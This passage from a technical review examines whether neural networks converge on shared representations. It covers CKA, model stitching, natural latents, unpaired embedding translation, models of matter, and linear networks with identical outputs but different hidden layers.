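| Maps allowed | Original and stretched copy | $(S,N_1)$ and $(SN_1,N_1)$ |
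|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | below 0 | 0 |
| The same with one overall scaling | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| All affine maps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Affine maps plus products of units | 1 | 1 |

The first entry is negative because no rotation can shrink the long column, so the errors are larger than the variance of the target. The networks are the same in every row, and only the allowed maps differ. The similarity of two representations is therefore undefined until someone chooses which maps to allow. Almudévar and Ortega regard that choice as a freedom rather than a defect. But if the family of maps is rich enough, any two networks that lose no information about their inputs count as identical.

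Almudévar and Ortega also analyse stitching, in which researchers feed one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two representations, and let the predictors be the second network's later layers, with or without one of the allowed maps in front. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ about the task is then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\big(0,\ \text{best stitched loss}-\text{original loss}\big).$$

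If the second network has a loss of 0.50 bits per picture with its own activations and 0.65 bits with stitched ones, stitching adds 0.15 bits. Again, testing one direction is not enough, because you can always compute a layer's output from its input by applying the layer, but you often can't compute the input from the output.

They also state that if stitching works perfectly in both directions, and both networks' later layers are optimal, the two representations contain identical information about the task. This doesn't follow. For example, suppose one network judges whether a photograph shows water from its left half, and another judges from its right half. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Either network's answer can replace the other's without changing the average loss, so stitching is perfect both ways. But the networks disagree on 18% of photographs, and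 someone who sees both answers has 0.26 bits of uncertainty left, compared with 0.47 for someone who sees only one. The proof shows that the representations are equally informative, not that they contain the same information. The formula for the stitching loss is still correct, but its family of predictors includes none that combine the two representations, so it counts the 0.21 bits gained from seeing the second answer as zero.

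The experiments covered 58 trained image classifiers with 14 architectures, on datasets from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from models trained on the same dataset. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. On a dataset with 100 fine classes in 20 broader groups, layers were nearly always at least as interchangeable for the broad groups as for the fine classes. When reconstruction was almost perfect, stitching almost always preserved over 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs stitched well despite poor reconstruction, presumably because the later layers used only part of what the representations contained.

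They also checked whether the standard scores track how much of one whole representation you can recover from another by rotating it and scaling it by a single factor. Across pairs of layers, the relation had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for CKA, 0.91 for RSA, and 0.65 for SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first discards each representation's smaller components. CKA is therefore a good proxy for this kind of recovery in these networks.

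The evidence for that is narrow. Almudévar and Ortega tested only supervised vision models, and they compared convolutional and fully connected networks only with others of the same type. The correlations come from the fully connected networks alone. They tested no transformers, the architecture used by the image and text models in the Platonic comparisons. Even a strong correlation over thousands of pairs doesn't determine one score from the other for any single pair. For example, the recodings in the table have a CKA of 0.5 and a reconstruction score of 0.25.

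### When one agent's variable must be a function of another's

Reconstruction gives credit for everything that two networks share. The natural abstraction hypothesis is only about certain variables, and the main theorem of Wentworth and Lorell identifies which variables one agent can count on finding in another's model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the observables with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem makes two assumptions:

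- Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Both latents mediate, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$, and also given Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$.

Alice can then be certain that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever mediating latent Bob has, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is also redundant, and therefore a natural latent.

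The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. If Alice can compute her latent from either observable alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent. $X_1$ itself mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, since nothing about $X_1$ is uncertain once you know it, and the same reasoning applies to $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

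The result also holds approximately when the conditions are met with small errors. If Bob's latent mediates with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's is redundant with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of two batches of a thousand coin flips, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The coin's bias mediates exactly, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

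In the three-coin world, if Alice's latent is $S$, she can be sure that Bob can compute it from his. She can't be sure of this with $(S,N_1)$, which also mediates, because Bob might have only $S$ and no way to work out $N_1$. Reconstruction of whole representations instead depends on how much variance the shared variables account for. In the pair with a CKA of 0.99, an affine map explains 90% of the variance in either direction, all of it due to $N_1$, even though one network lacks $S$. The theorem doesn't apply to that network because its latent, $(3N_1,N_2)$, doesn't mediate. In the pair that shares $S$ and has a CKA of 0.01, an affine map explains only 10% of the variance.

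Applying the theorem to trained networks is difficult. An image classifier outputs probabilities for labels, not for pictures, so there may be no distribution over observables on which two classifiers could agree. Mediation can also hold trivially. If a layer gives every input a different activation vector, the vector determines both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so they are independent given it. The theorem then implies that the layer determines every natural latent, but this is equally true of a layer with random weights.

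### A function that nobody can compute

The case of random weights is an instance of a general criticism that Chan and colleagues made in 2023. They objected that the mathematical results on natural abstractions all use information theory, which ignores how a system encodes its information. Their example was a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to perform but that no practical computer could undo. The scrambled message has all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Chan and colleagues argued that when people say two minds have the same concept, they mean that translating between the two is fairly easy. They thought the results might carry over to a version of information theory with computational limits, but that this could well take significant new work.

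Wentworth replied that he totally agreed, had spent most of the previous month on the problem, and expected to keep working on it. The theorem he and Lorell published in 2025 still uses ordinary conditional entropy, so the objection applies to it too.

You can't simply substitute usable information into the theorem, though it looks like the natural replacement. Let Alice's latent be $S$, and let Bob's be $(SN_1,N_1)$, which recodes $X_1$ and therefore mediates. Alice can read $S$ linearly from either observable, so her latent is redundant even for linear predictors. Yet Bob's latent has no linearly usable information about $S$. A version of the theorem for linear predictors would need a further assumption about Bob's encoding, which mediation and redundancy don't provide.

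Whether trained networks have encodings that are easy to translate is therefore an empirical question. High similarity scores are some evidence that they do, since a high CKA suggests that a rotation recovers much of one representation from another. Experiments that build a working translator are better evidence, especially if the translator is learned without examples of matching items.

### Translating embeddings without matching examples

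A text embedding model turns a passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models usually give the same passage very different vectors. If you have both models' vectors for many passages, it is easy to fit a translation between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns a translation without any such pairs. They assumed a stronger form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data become so alike that a translation between them can be learned from unmatched examples.

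For each model, one small network maps its embeddings into a shared space, and another maps points in the shared space back to that model's embeddings. Between them is a network that both models use. Training had four goals:

- A separate classifier should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
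- An embedding translated to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
- The inner products between embeddings should survive translation.

The last goal is explicitly to match geometry. When Jha and colleagues left it out, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to about zero. Leaving out the third goal had the same effect.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage embedded by both. They then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the other model's nearest embedding belonged to the same passage. Three of their five main text models are built on the same base network, BERT, and among those three the nearest embedding almost always belonged to the right passage even without translation. The table therefore covers only the 14 translations between models with different base networks, where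 untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

| Test texts | Candidates | Right text nearest | Average cosine similarity to the right vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% | 0.74–0.87 |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 0.67–0.85 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 0.66–0.85 |

The first row shows that the relations among the vectors alone were enough to find the right passage among thousands.

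On medical records, the cosine similarities are about as high as on the Wikipedia material, but most translated vectors are matched to the wrong record. For translations from the models GTR to E5, the cosine similarity is 0.83 on the Wikipedia material, with 84% of matches correct, and 0.82 on medical records, with 1% correct. Medical records probably resemble one another so much that a translated vector can be close to the right vector and still closer to many others.

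Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated embeddings preserve named variables, such as a patient's diseases or a tweet's topic. For each translated medical record, they found the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of them applied to the patient. When the two models had different base networks, the success rate was 9–36%, compared with 76–100% for the models' own embeddings. For the topics of tweets, translated embeddings did about as well as the originals. The translators keep broad topics but lose much of the finer information that both models had.

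The method was also unstable. Only three of 15 training runs for a pair of unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The published results come from the best of several runs. Accuracy when translating to and from CLIP, which learned from both pictures and text, ranged from 0% to 72%.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a much simpler translator. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across the two models by comparing how similar the cluster centres are to one another within each model. It describes every passage by its similarity to the matched centres, pairs passages with similar descriptions, and fits a rotation to these rough pairs. It then repeatedly improves both the pairs and the map. The final map is linear and close to a rotation. It matched or beat vec2vec's accuracy with about 60,000 embeddings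 instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. A flexible network could in principle map between two quite different spaces, so the success of a near-rotation is stronger evidence that these models have similar geometry.

### What unpaired translation adds to a score

Computing CKA requires knowing which rows of the two tables belong to the same stimulus. An unpaired method has to infer this, which is possible only if the arrangement of the vectors is distinctive. Suppose two networks both have the representation $(S,N_1)$. Their CKA is 1, but the four possible vectors are the corners of a square, and a square looks the same after eight different rotations and reflections. Without pairs, there is no way to tell which of the eight is right. Successful translation is therefore evidence that the items' relations to one another are enough to identify them, which even a CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee.

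A map can fit one set of vectors to the other perfectly and still be wrong, though. For the networks $(3N_1,S)$ and $(3N_1,N_2)$, both sets are the corners of the same rectangle. A map that turns $S$ into $N_2$ fits perfectly, recovers every original vector when reversed and preserves every inner product, but it gives the right vector only half the time. Detecting this error requires testing the fitted map on some true pairs.

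Success with vec2vec also doesn't show that the shared information is redundant, because both models read the same passage and could match it by its exact wording. Pictures and captions are a better test. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to connect seven vision encoders with three text encoders, using photographs and captions from separate halves of the COCO dataset. They ran each method on every pair of encoders with five random seeds, which gave 105 cases per method. They measured error as the average share of captions that ranked above a picture's own caption, so chance is 0.5. They counted any error over 0.05 as a failure.

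| Method | Average error | Failures out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 |
| Rotation fitted to each pair of encoders | 0.146 | 68 |
| Rotation fitted to pooled encoders | 0.010 | 0 |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 |

The third method alternates between guessing which captions go with which pictures and fitting a rotation to the guesses. The fourth does the same after combining encoders. All the vision encoders process the same pictures, so their vectors can be joined end to end and compressed to 768 dimensions. The text encoders' vectors are combined in the same way. After one search for a rotation between the combined vision vectors and the combined text vectors, a simple calculation gives a map for each pair of encoders.

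Pooling seems to work because it averages out each encoder's peculiarities. The CKA between the two pools was 0.73, while individual pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. Across 39 fits with different sets of vision encoders, higher CKA went with lower error (a rank correlation of −0.88). Within one dataset and one family of methods, CKA was therefore a good indicator of how well translation would work.

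The translation is still coarse. COCO's validation set has 40,504 pairs, so an average error of 0.01 means that about 400 captions rank ahead of the right one on average. Even with the rotation fitted to true pairs, about 150 would rank ahead. This coarseness agrees with Koepke and colleagues' finding that image and text models share neighbourhoods of about a hundredth of a collection but little finer detail.

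Mapping between representations is far more precise when the two views have nearly the same content. Yin and colleagues fitted a map between pools of English and Chinese sentence encoders, using a different half of a collection of translated talks for each language. The map ranked the correct Chinese sentence first for 89.5% of English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to true pairs. A sentence and its translation share most of their meaning but hardly any of their wording, so these encoders can't have matched through spelling or word order. Their agreement must come from information that is redundant between the two languages, although the experiment doesn't identify which variables carry it.

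The method failed to match radiology images such as X-rays to their captions, or molecules to their descriptions. Its errors were 0.51 and 0.52, about what guessing would give. Using true pairs lowered the errors to 0.15 and 0.06, so for molecules in particular, a good linear map existed and the method missed it. More searching wouldn't have helped, because the wrong maps scored better than the right ones on the quantity the method maximises, as can happen with the two rectangles. Yin and colleagues could detect these failures without true pairs by checking whether maps fitted to other encoders chose the same matches, which they almost never did for radiology and molecules.

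## Models of molecules and materials: shared physics or shared training data

People choose what to photograph and what to write in a caption, so an image model and a text model may agree because both reflect human interests. Models of atoms depend less on those interests. The most common kind, an interatomic potential, takes the types and positions of the atoms in a molecule or crystal and predicts its energy and the force on each atom. It learns from quantum-mechanical calculations instead of human descriptions. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and concluded that the better ones are converging on a common representation of physical reality. People have cited this result in favour of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

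### Fifty-nine models of matter

Of the 59 entries, 34 are interatomic potentials. The rest are models that read chemical notation, protein models, a random baseline, and three general language models that each appear three times with different prompts or inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues sampled 50,000 structures from each of five collections: small organic molecules (QM9), larger and more varied molecules (OMol25), two sets of inorganic materials (OMat24 and sAlex), and proteins. For each structure, they recorded each model's last hidden layer and averaged the features over all the atoms.

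Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. They used $k=25$, and the ranking of model pairs mostly stayed the same for $k$ from 2 to 2,500. They also used distance correlation, which compares two complete tables of distances.

On small molecules, the potentials agreed strongly with one another. Some also agreed with models that take SMILES as input, a text notation that gives a molecule's atoms and bonds but not the atoms' positions. These scores were higher than any CKNNA scores between image and text models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that nearly all QM9 molecules are close to their lowest-energy shape, so the bonds largely determine where the atoms are. The two inputs therefore contain much the same information, which is seldom true of a picture and its caption.

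When the general language models received SMILES strings, their representations matched those of the potentials about as well as the specialised notation models' did. When they received a list of atomic coordinates instead, their representations were close to noise. The coordinates determine the bonds, but these models could not use that information.

Edamadaka and colleagues base the claim of convergence on a comparison between similarity and accuracy. For each potential, they removed the part of the energy that a linear formula could predict from the number of atoms of each element, then measured the error in what remained. On 1,000 OMat24 materials, potentials with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium.

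Shared training data could produce the same trend. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24. Other potentials trained on OMat24 should be more accurate on it, and they may resemble UMA Medium because they learned from the same examples. But the trend also appears within families, including three EquiformerV2 models of different sizes that were all trained on OMat24. Shared data therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the EquiformerV2 comparison includes only three models.

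On small molecules, MACE-OFF predicted energies accurately but was unlike the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it occupies a "local optimum", because the Orb V3 model that the others resembled does much better on a broader set of molecules. MACE-OFF looks less isolated in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well a linear map can compute one potential's features from another's. On organic structures, a map from the features of a MACE model trained on materials reproduced MACE-OFF's features with an error of 0.02. The square of the error is the share of variance left unexplained, here 0.04%. In the opposite direction the error was 0.36, which leaves 13% unexplained. MACE-OFF's features may therefore contain a subset of the information in the other model's, arranged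 so differently that CKNNA gives the two models a low similarity score.

### Averages and single atoms

Agreement also depends on whether you compare whole structures or single atoms. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that two studies of the same families of potentials reached opposite results. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged features over each structure and found strong agreement between MACE and the "conservative" versions of Orb V3, which calculate forces from the predicted energy. Li and Walsh compared individual atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap in neighbours between Orb V3 and MACE. The studies also used different data and different scores, so Shi and colleagues propose running both scores on the same samples and features.

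Averaging over atoms could by itself greatly increase the similarity score. Suppose that two models each represent an atom by a single number, which is the sum of a shared part and a private part. The shared part has variance 1 and is the same for every atom in a structure and for both models. The private part has variance 9 and varies independently between atoms and between models. For single atoms, the correlation between the models is $1/(1+9)=0.1$ and the CKA is 0.01. Averaging over 90 atoms reduces the variance of the private part to 0.1, which raises the correlation to $1/1.1=0.91$ and the CKA to 0.83.

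In this example, the part that survives averaging is redundant across atoms, so high agreement on averages and low agreement on single atoms is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the researcher selected that part by averaging, and the models may use the details that averaging removes just as much. An average can also preserve quantities that can't be read from any single atom, such as the share of atoms that are oxygen.

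Chorna and colleagues tested descriptions of a structure that combine the average of its atoms' features with statistics on how those features vary between atoms, such as their variance and skewness. The average error of the linear map between models rose to 0.87, compared with 0.66 for single atoms. Part of this increase may reflect the difficulty of fitting much longer vectors to only a few thousand structures.

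Shi and colleagues have two further concerns about the scores. The first is that Edamadaka and colleagues did not compare them with scores from shuffled structures, so some of the trend with accuracy could reflect a rising chance level. They used one fixed layer per model, so searching over layers can't have inflated the scores, but distance correlation can still rise with the number of units, as CKA does. The second concern is about proteins, where sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as well as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. With 25 neighbours among 50,000 proteins, many may be close evolutionary relatives, which have similar sequences and shapes. Models could match these relatives without learning how a sequence determines a shape. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the agreement a simple comparison of sequences would produce.

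### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

Most of the potentials were trained on inorganic materials, so Edamadaka and colleagues used the molecules in OMol25 to test them on unfamiliar structures. They report that nearly all the models collapse onto a "low-information representation". The models predicted energies poorly, yet by some measures they were more similar to each other than they were on familiar materials.

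Losing information can raise a similarity score. The CKA between the two gear networks rose to 1 when every gear turned at the same speed. Here the structures still differ, but the models' units no longer reflect the difference. Suppose that two potentials share a unit for the number of atoms, and that each has a second unit, with the same variance, for a different detail of the bonds. If the three variables are uncorrelated, the CKA is 0.5. If each detail unit's output is constant across unfamiliar molecules, the CKA on those molecules rises to 1, although each model has lost one of its two variables.

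The evidence for the collapse comes mainly from information imbalance, which uses the rank of neighbours. For each structure, find its nearest neighbour in model $f$, then look up the rank of that neighbour in model $g$. With $N$ structures,

$$\Delta(f\to g)\approx\frac{2}{N}\times\text{average rank in } g.$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours always match, and about 1 if the models are unrelated, because the average rank is then about $N/2$. On OMol25, most pairs of models had low values in both directions, while on OMat24 the values were more spread out and many were high.

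Agreement on a crude classification is enough to produce a low imbalance. Suppose two models sort 50,000 molecules into the same 100 groups of 500, but their neighbour rankings within each group are unrelated. The nearest neighbour in one model then has an average rank of 250 in the other, so the imbalance is only 0.01. But at $k=25$ the models share only about 5% of their neighbours (25/499). This would explain why the global measures showed more agreement on OMol25 than on OMat24, while CKNNA showed less.

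Imbalance compares the models only with each other, so a low value does not establish that they contain little information. Two identical models would score 0 however much information they contained. Intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many variables are needed to describe a set of vectors, was about 10 for both OMol25 and OMat24, which also fits poorly with a drastic collapse.

The poor energy predictions are better evidence that the features lack information, but they have other possible causes. The features may contain enough information to predict the energy of an organic molecule, but the model's final layers may use them badly because they were trained on crystals. The energies in OMol25 also come from a different approximation to quantum mechanics. Fitting new predictors to the features on some OMol25 molecules and testing them on others would distinguish between these possibilities.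 Until then, loss of information is a plausible but unproven explanation of the agreement.

### What the models know about energy

Physics is a good place to test the hypothesis because some of the variables that matter are known in advance. For example, every structure in OMat24 comes with a calculated energy. Researchers could fit the same kind of predictor to each model's features and check whether it recovers the energy of new structures. This would test directly whether the models share that variable, even if they arrange the structures differently.

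Edamadaka and colleagues didn't run this test. They calculated energy errors from the potentials' own outputs and similarity scores from the hidden layers. An accurate potential's last hidden layer must contain the information needed to compute energy. Training required this, and it follows from the potential's accuracy alone, so a high similarity score adds no further evidence for it.

Even for an accurate potential, the averaged features may not be enough to recover the predicted energy. These models typically compute a contribution from each atom and add the contributions up. If the last step is linear, you can compute the average contribution from the average features, but otherwise you may not be able to. For example, if two atoms have features of 1 and −1 and the last step squares them, the contributions add up to 2. The average feature is 0, the same as for two atoms with features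 of 0, whose contributions add up to 0.

The notation models would be more informative, since they were not trained on energies. If a simple predictor could use these models' features to recover the part of a new molecule's energy that the counts of each element don't predict, that would be evidence of a shared physical variable that training had not imposed.

Even a shared representation of energy would not be enough to support the hypothesis, which concerns redundant information. The energy of a molecule is roughly the sum of contributions from its parts. If the contributions of two halves are independent and have equal variance, knowing one accounts for only 50% of the variance of the total, so the total energy is not redundant over the two halves. In Wentworth's box of bouncing balls, the total energy is redundant over time because it is conserved. But interatomic potentials predict only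 potential energy, which changes whenever the atoms speed up or slow down.

Crystals have better candidates, such as composition, lattice type and energy per atom. In a perfect crystal, the same small arrangement of atoms repeats throughout, so any piece larger than the repeating unit determines all three. They are therefore redundant over large pieces, though not over single atoms. The study did not test whether the models share any of these quantities. Its closest result to a test of redundancy is the agreement between notation models and potentials on QM9, where a molecule's bonds can be recovered from either input, but nobody has identified which variables produce that agreement.

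### Overlapping data and human selection

These models could agree for at least three reasons: the structure of the world, overlap in their training data, and similarity between the models themselves. Their training data overlaps extensively. Thirty of the 34 potentials were trained on at least one of three datasets (MPtrj, sAlex and OMat24), and the last two both derive from a larger collection, Alexandria.

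Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data mattered more than architecture on familiar materials. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj. On OMol25, the models grouped by architecture instead.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, offer a broader version of the data explanation. They accept that models of language, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but separate this from four further claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, and take no position on the other three. In one of their examples, the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese,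 and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours too, even though dragons do not exist.

Ramidi and Scharp trace the shared structure to human experience. People encounter mountains, trails and tents together, so they write about and photograph them together. Cameras and microphones reinforce the effect, because engineers design them around human eyes and ears. On this account, models trained on human records would share this structure even if other creatures divided up the world differently.

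The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with much of this argument because it doesn't require concepts to be fundamental. Its standard example, temperature, summarizes the motion of many particles. Ramidi and Scharp's own causal account also begins with patterns in the world that people then experience. Their objection is therefore stronger against the Platonic hypothesis than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The remaining concern is that human selection may determine which of the world's patterns reach the models.

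Models of matter can test that possibility better than models of photographs. One could train some potentials on materials that chemists chose to study and others on randomly generated arrangements of atoms, using the same quantum-mechanical method to calculate the energies for both. If potentials agreed with others in their own group but not with those in the other group, even on new structures that both groups predicted well, selection would be the better explanation. If a named variable such as the type of lattice could be recovered equally well from both groups, the better explanation would be the structure of the world. Ramidi and Scharp propose a similar test with several kinds of data from one simulated world, as well as comparisons with animals that perceive the world differently.

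### Similar learners

Another explanation is that the learners themselves are alike. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to reach the same concepts. Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A player that scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half benefits from the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A player that scores points for a white border around a black centre benefits from "border" and "centre". Both see the same grid, and a player with enough memory could use a separate rule for each pixel and need none of these concepts. The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all four respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

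The best reply, in the comments under the essay, is that convergence does require mostly the same environment, but not the same goals or constraints. If systems with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis, provided that the goals required fairly general abilities and the systems had acquired them. Differences in senses matter less as ability grows. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they came to have the concept. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but they should draw them from the same discrete set.

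Chorna and colleagues compared models that differ in various ways. The table gives the error when a linear map predicts one model's features for single atoms from another's.

| What differs between the models | Error | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training data and training method (average over four potentials) | 0.66 | 44% |
| Training data (average over MACE models) | 0.31 | 10% |
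| Training target: from energy model to electron model | 0.68 | 46% |
| Training target: from electron model to energy model | 0.56 | 31% |

The last two rows compare models with nearly the same architecture and the same training structures. One learned to predict energies and forces, and the other learned to predict the density of states, which describes the energy levels available to electrons. Changing the target made about as much difference as changing almost everything else, which favours the essay's emphasis on goals. Chorna and colleagues explain that such differences are possible because a model could represent energy in one feature and use all its other features for unrelated properties of the structure.

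However, neither target is a general one, so the reply in the comments still applies. The errors also cover all the features at once, and two models can differ greatly overall while both contain a redundant variable. A sharper comparison would fit predictors for a variable that is not part of either target, such as the lattice type in crystals. The result would favor the essay's explanation if only the model whose target benefits from that variable contained it, and the natural abstraction hypothesis if models with many different targets all contained it.

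### Convergence that depends on design

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between these two, which is that many learners will agree, but only while certain features of their design stay in place. In biology, sharks and dolphins share a body shape that depends on having a spine, while an octopus, which has no spine, hunts in the same sea with a different body. The essay's example from machine learning is a study by Fort and a colleague of image classifiers, whose match with people on ordinary photographs hid a difference that depended on the classifiers' design. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples correctly, as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make them label an apple as a toaster. When classifiers had to give consistent answers at several resolutions, fooling them required changes that people could recognise, such as adding a dark outline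 to make a cloud look like a mountain.

One commenter objected that the pressures behind convergence may be nearly universal, since any learner has to predict its observations with limited time and memory. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, this hypothesis predicts the same agreement as the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two differ only if convergence also requires learners to have something else in common.

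A molecule's energy doesn't change when you rotate the molecule. MACE and EquiformerV2 have this symmetry built into their architecture, and the conservative Orb V3 potentials have a training penalty that encourages it. On small molecules, the conservative Orb V3 models agreed strongly with MACE and EquiformerV2, while the "direct" Orb V3 models, which lack the penalty, agreed only weakly. Some of the direct models trained on the same data as conservative ones, so the difference in design probably matters.

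But rotational symmetry is also a fact about physics, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of the world it models. A model may be able to learn the symmetry from enough examples without having it built in. One test would be to train direct models on more and more data and track their agreement with MACE, both on single atoms and on averages. If the gap closed, the design would only have helped models reach something they could learn from data anyway. If the gap remained after the direct models had become equally accurate, the agreement would depend on the design, as the convergent hypothesis predicts.

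## Linear networks with the same outputs and different hidden representations

Two models can be equally accurate and still have different hidden representations. This is hard to study in large models, because nobody can list all the ways a large model could solve its task. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) listed all the solutions for one of the simplest networks with a hidden layer. The network takes an input vector $x$, computes hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and outputs $y=W_2h$. With no nonlinearity between the layers, the output depends on the weights only through the product $W_2W_1$. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and they can give very different hidden activations for the same input.

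Take any invertible matrix $Q$, which means that another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, undoes its effect. Replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. Then

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x,$$

so the output is the same for every input. But the hidden activations are now $Qh$. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors of all the stimuli, the table of inner products between stimuli changes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top QH$. The two tables agree for every possible stimulus set only if $Q^\top Q=I$, which means that $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

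### Three networks that report speed and temperature

Suppose that the inputs are a gear's speed and temperature, measured from their averages, and that the task is to output both unchanged. Let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In network A, both layers are the identity matrix. In network B, the first layer is $Q$ and the second is $Q^{-1}$. In network C, the first layer is $Q^{-1}$ and the second is $Q$. All three output the correct speed and temperature of every possible gear. The table shows how they represent a fast gear of average temperature, with input $(1,0)$, and a hot gear of average speed, with input $(0,1)$.

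| Network | Fast gear | Hot gear | Cosine similarity of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 |
| B | $(2,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 0.95 |
| C | $(1,-1)$ | $(-1,2)$ | −0.95 |

The hidden representations of the two gears are unrelated in A, nearly the same in B and nearly opposite in C. On four gears whose speed and temperature are each +1 or −1, the CKA is 0.72 between A and B, 0.72 between A and C, and 2/47, or about 0.04, between B and C. A linear predictor can still recover speed and temperature perfectly from any of the three hidden layers, so a score of 0.04 would not be evidence that B and C had failed to learn the same variables.

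Networks with identical hidden layers can also have different outputs, as the three-coin networks did. If you swap the rows of A's second layer, the new network outputs temperature where A outputs speed, but its hidden layer is the same as A's.

### Four families of solutions

In this example, the solutions differ only in the matrix $Q$, but most tasks let them differ in more ways. Suppose the task is to report only speed, and the training gears vary in speed and temperature but are all the same colour. Speed is relevant to the task, temperature is irrelevant, and colour is unobserved. Braun and colleagues describe every solution with the lowest possible training error by how it handles these three kinds of input. They then pick out three families of solutions that each also minimise another quantity. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs.

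| Family | Quantity minimised as well as training error | Is the hidden similarity matrix fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | No |
| Least-squares solutions | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the overall map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the size of the hidden activations and output weights | Yes, by the outputs |
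| Minimum weight-norm solutions | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the size of all the weights | Yes, by the inputs and outputs |

A general linear solution may respond to colour in any way, since training never tests that response. A least-squares solution gives the same output whatever the colour. Its hidden layer can still strongly represent temperature, as long as the second layer cancels it. In the minimum representation-norm family, the hidden layer does not represent temperature, because the extra activity would increase the norm. In the minimum weight-norm family, the hidden layer represents neither temperature nor colour.

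In the last two families, the hidden vectors can still rotate, so individual units differ between networks, but each family has only one possible table of inner products between the hidden vectors. For minimum representation-norm solutions, Braun and colleagues show that this table is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the network's outputs. Stimuli with similar correct answers therefore have similar hidden vectors. The two families coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise their tables differ, so RSA can show a mismatch between networks with identical outputs even when both belong to these families.

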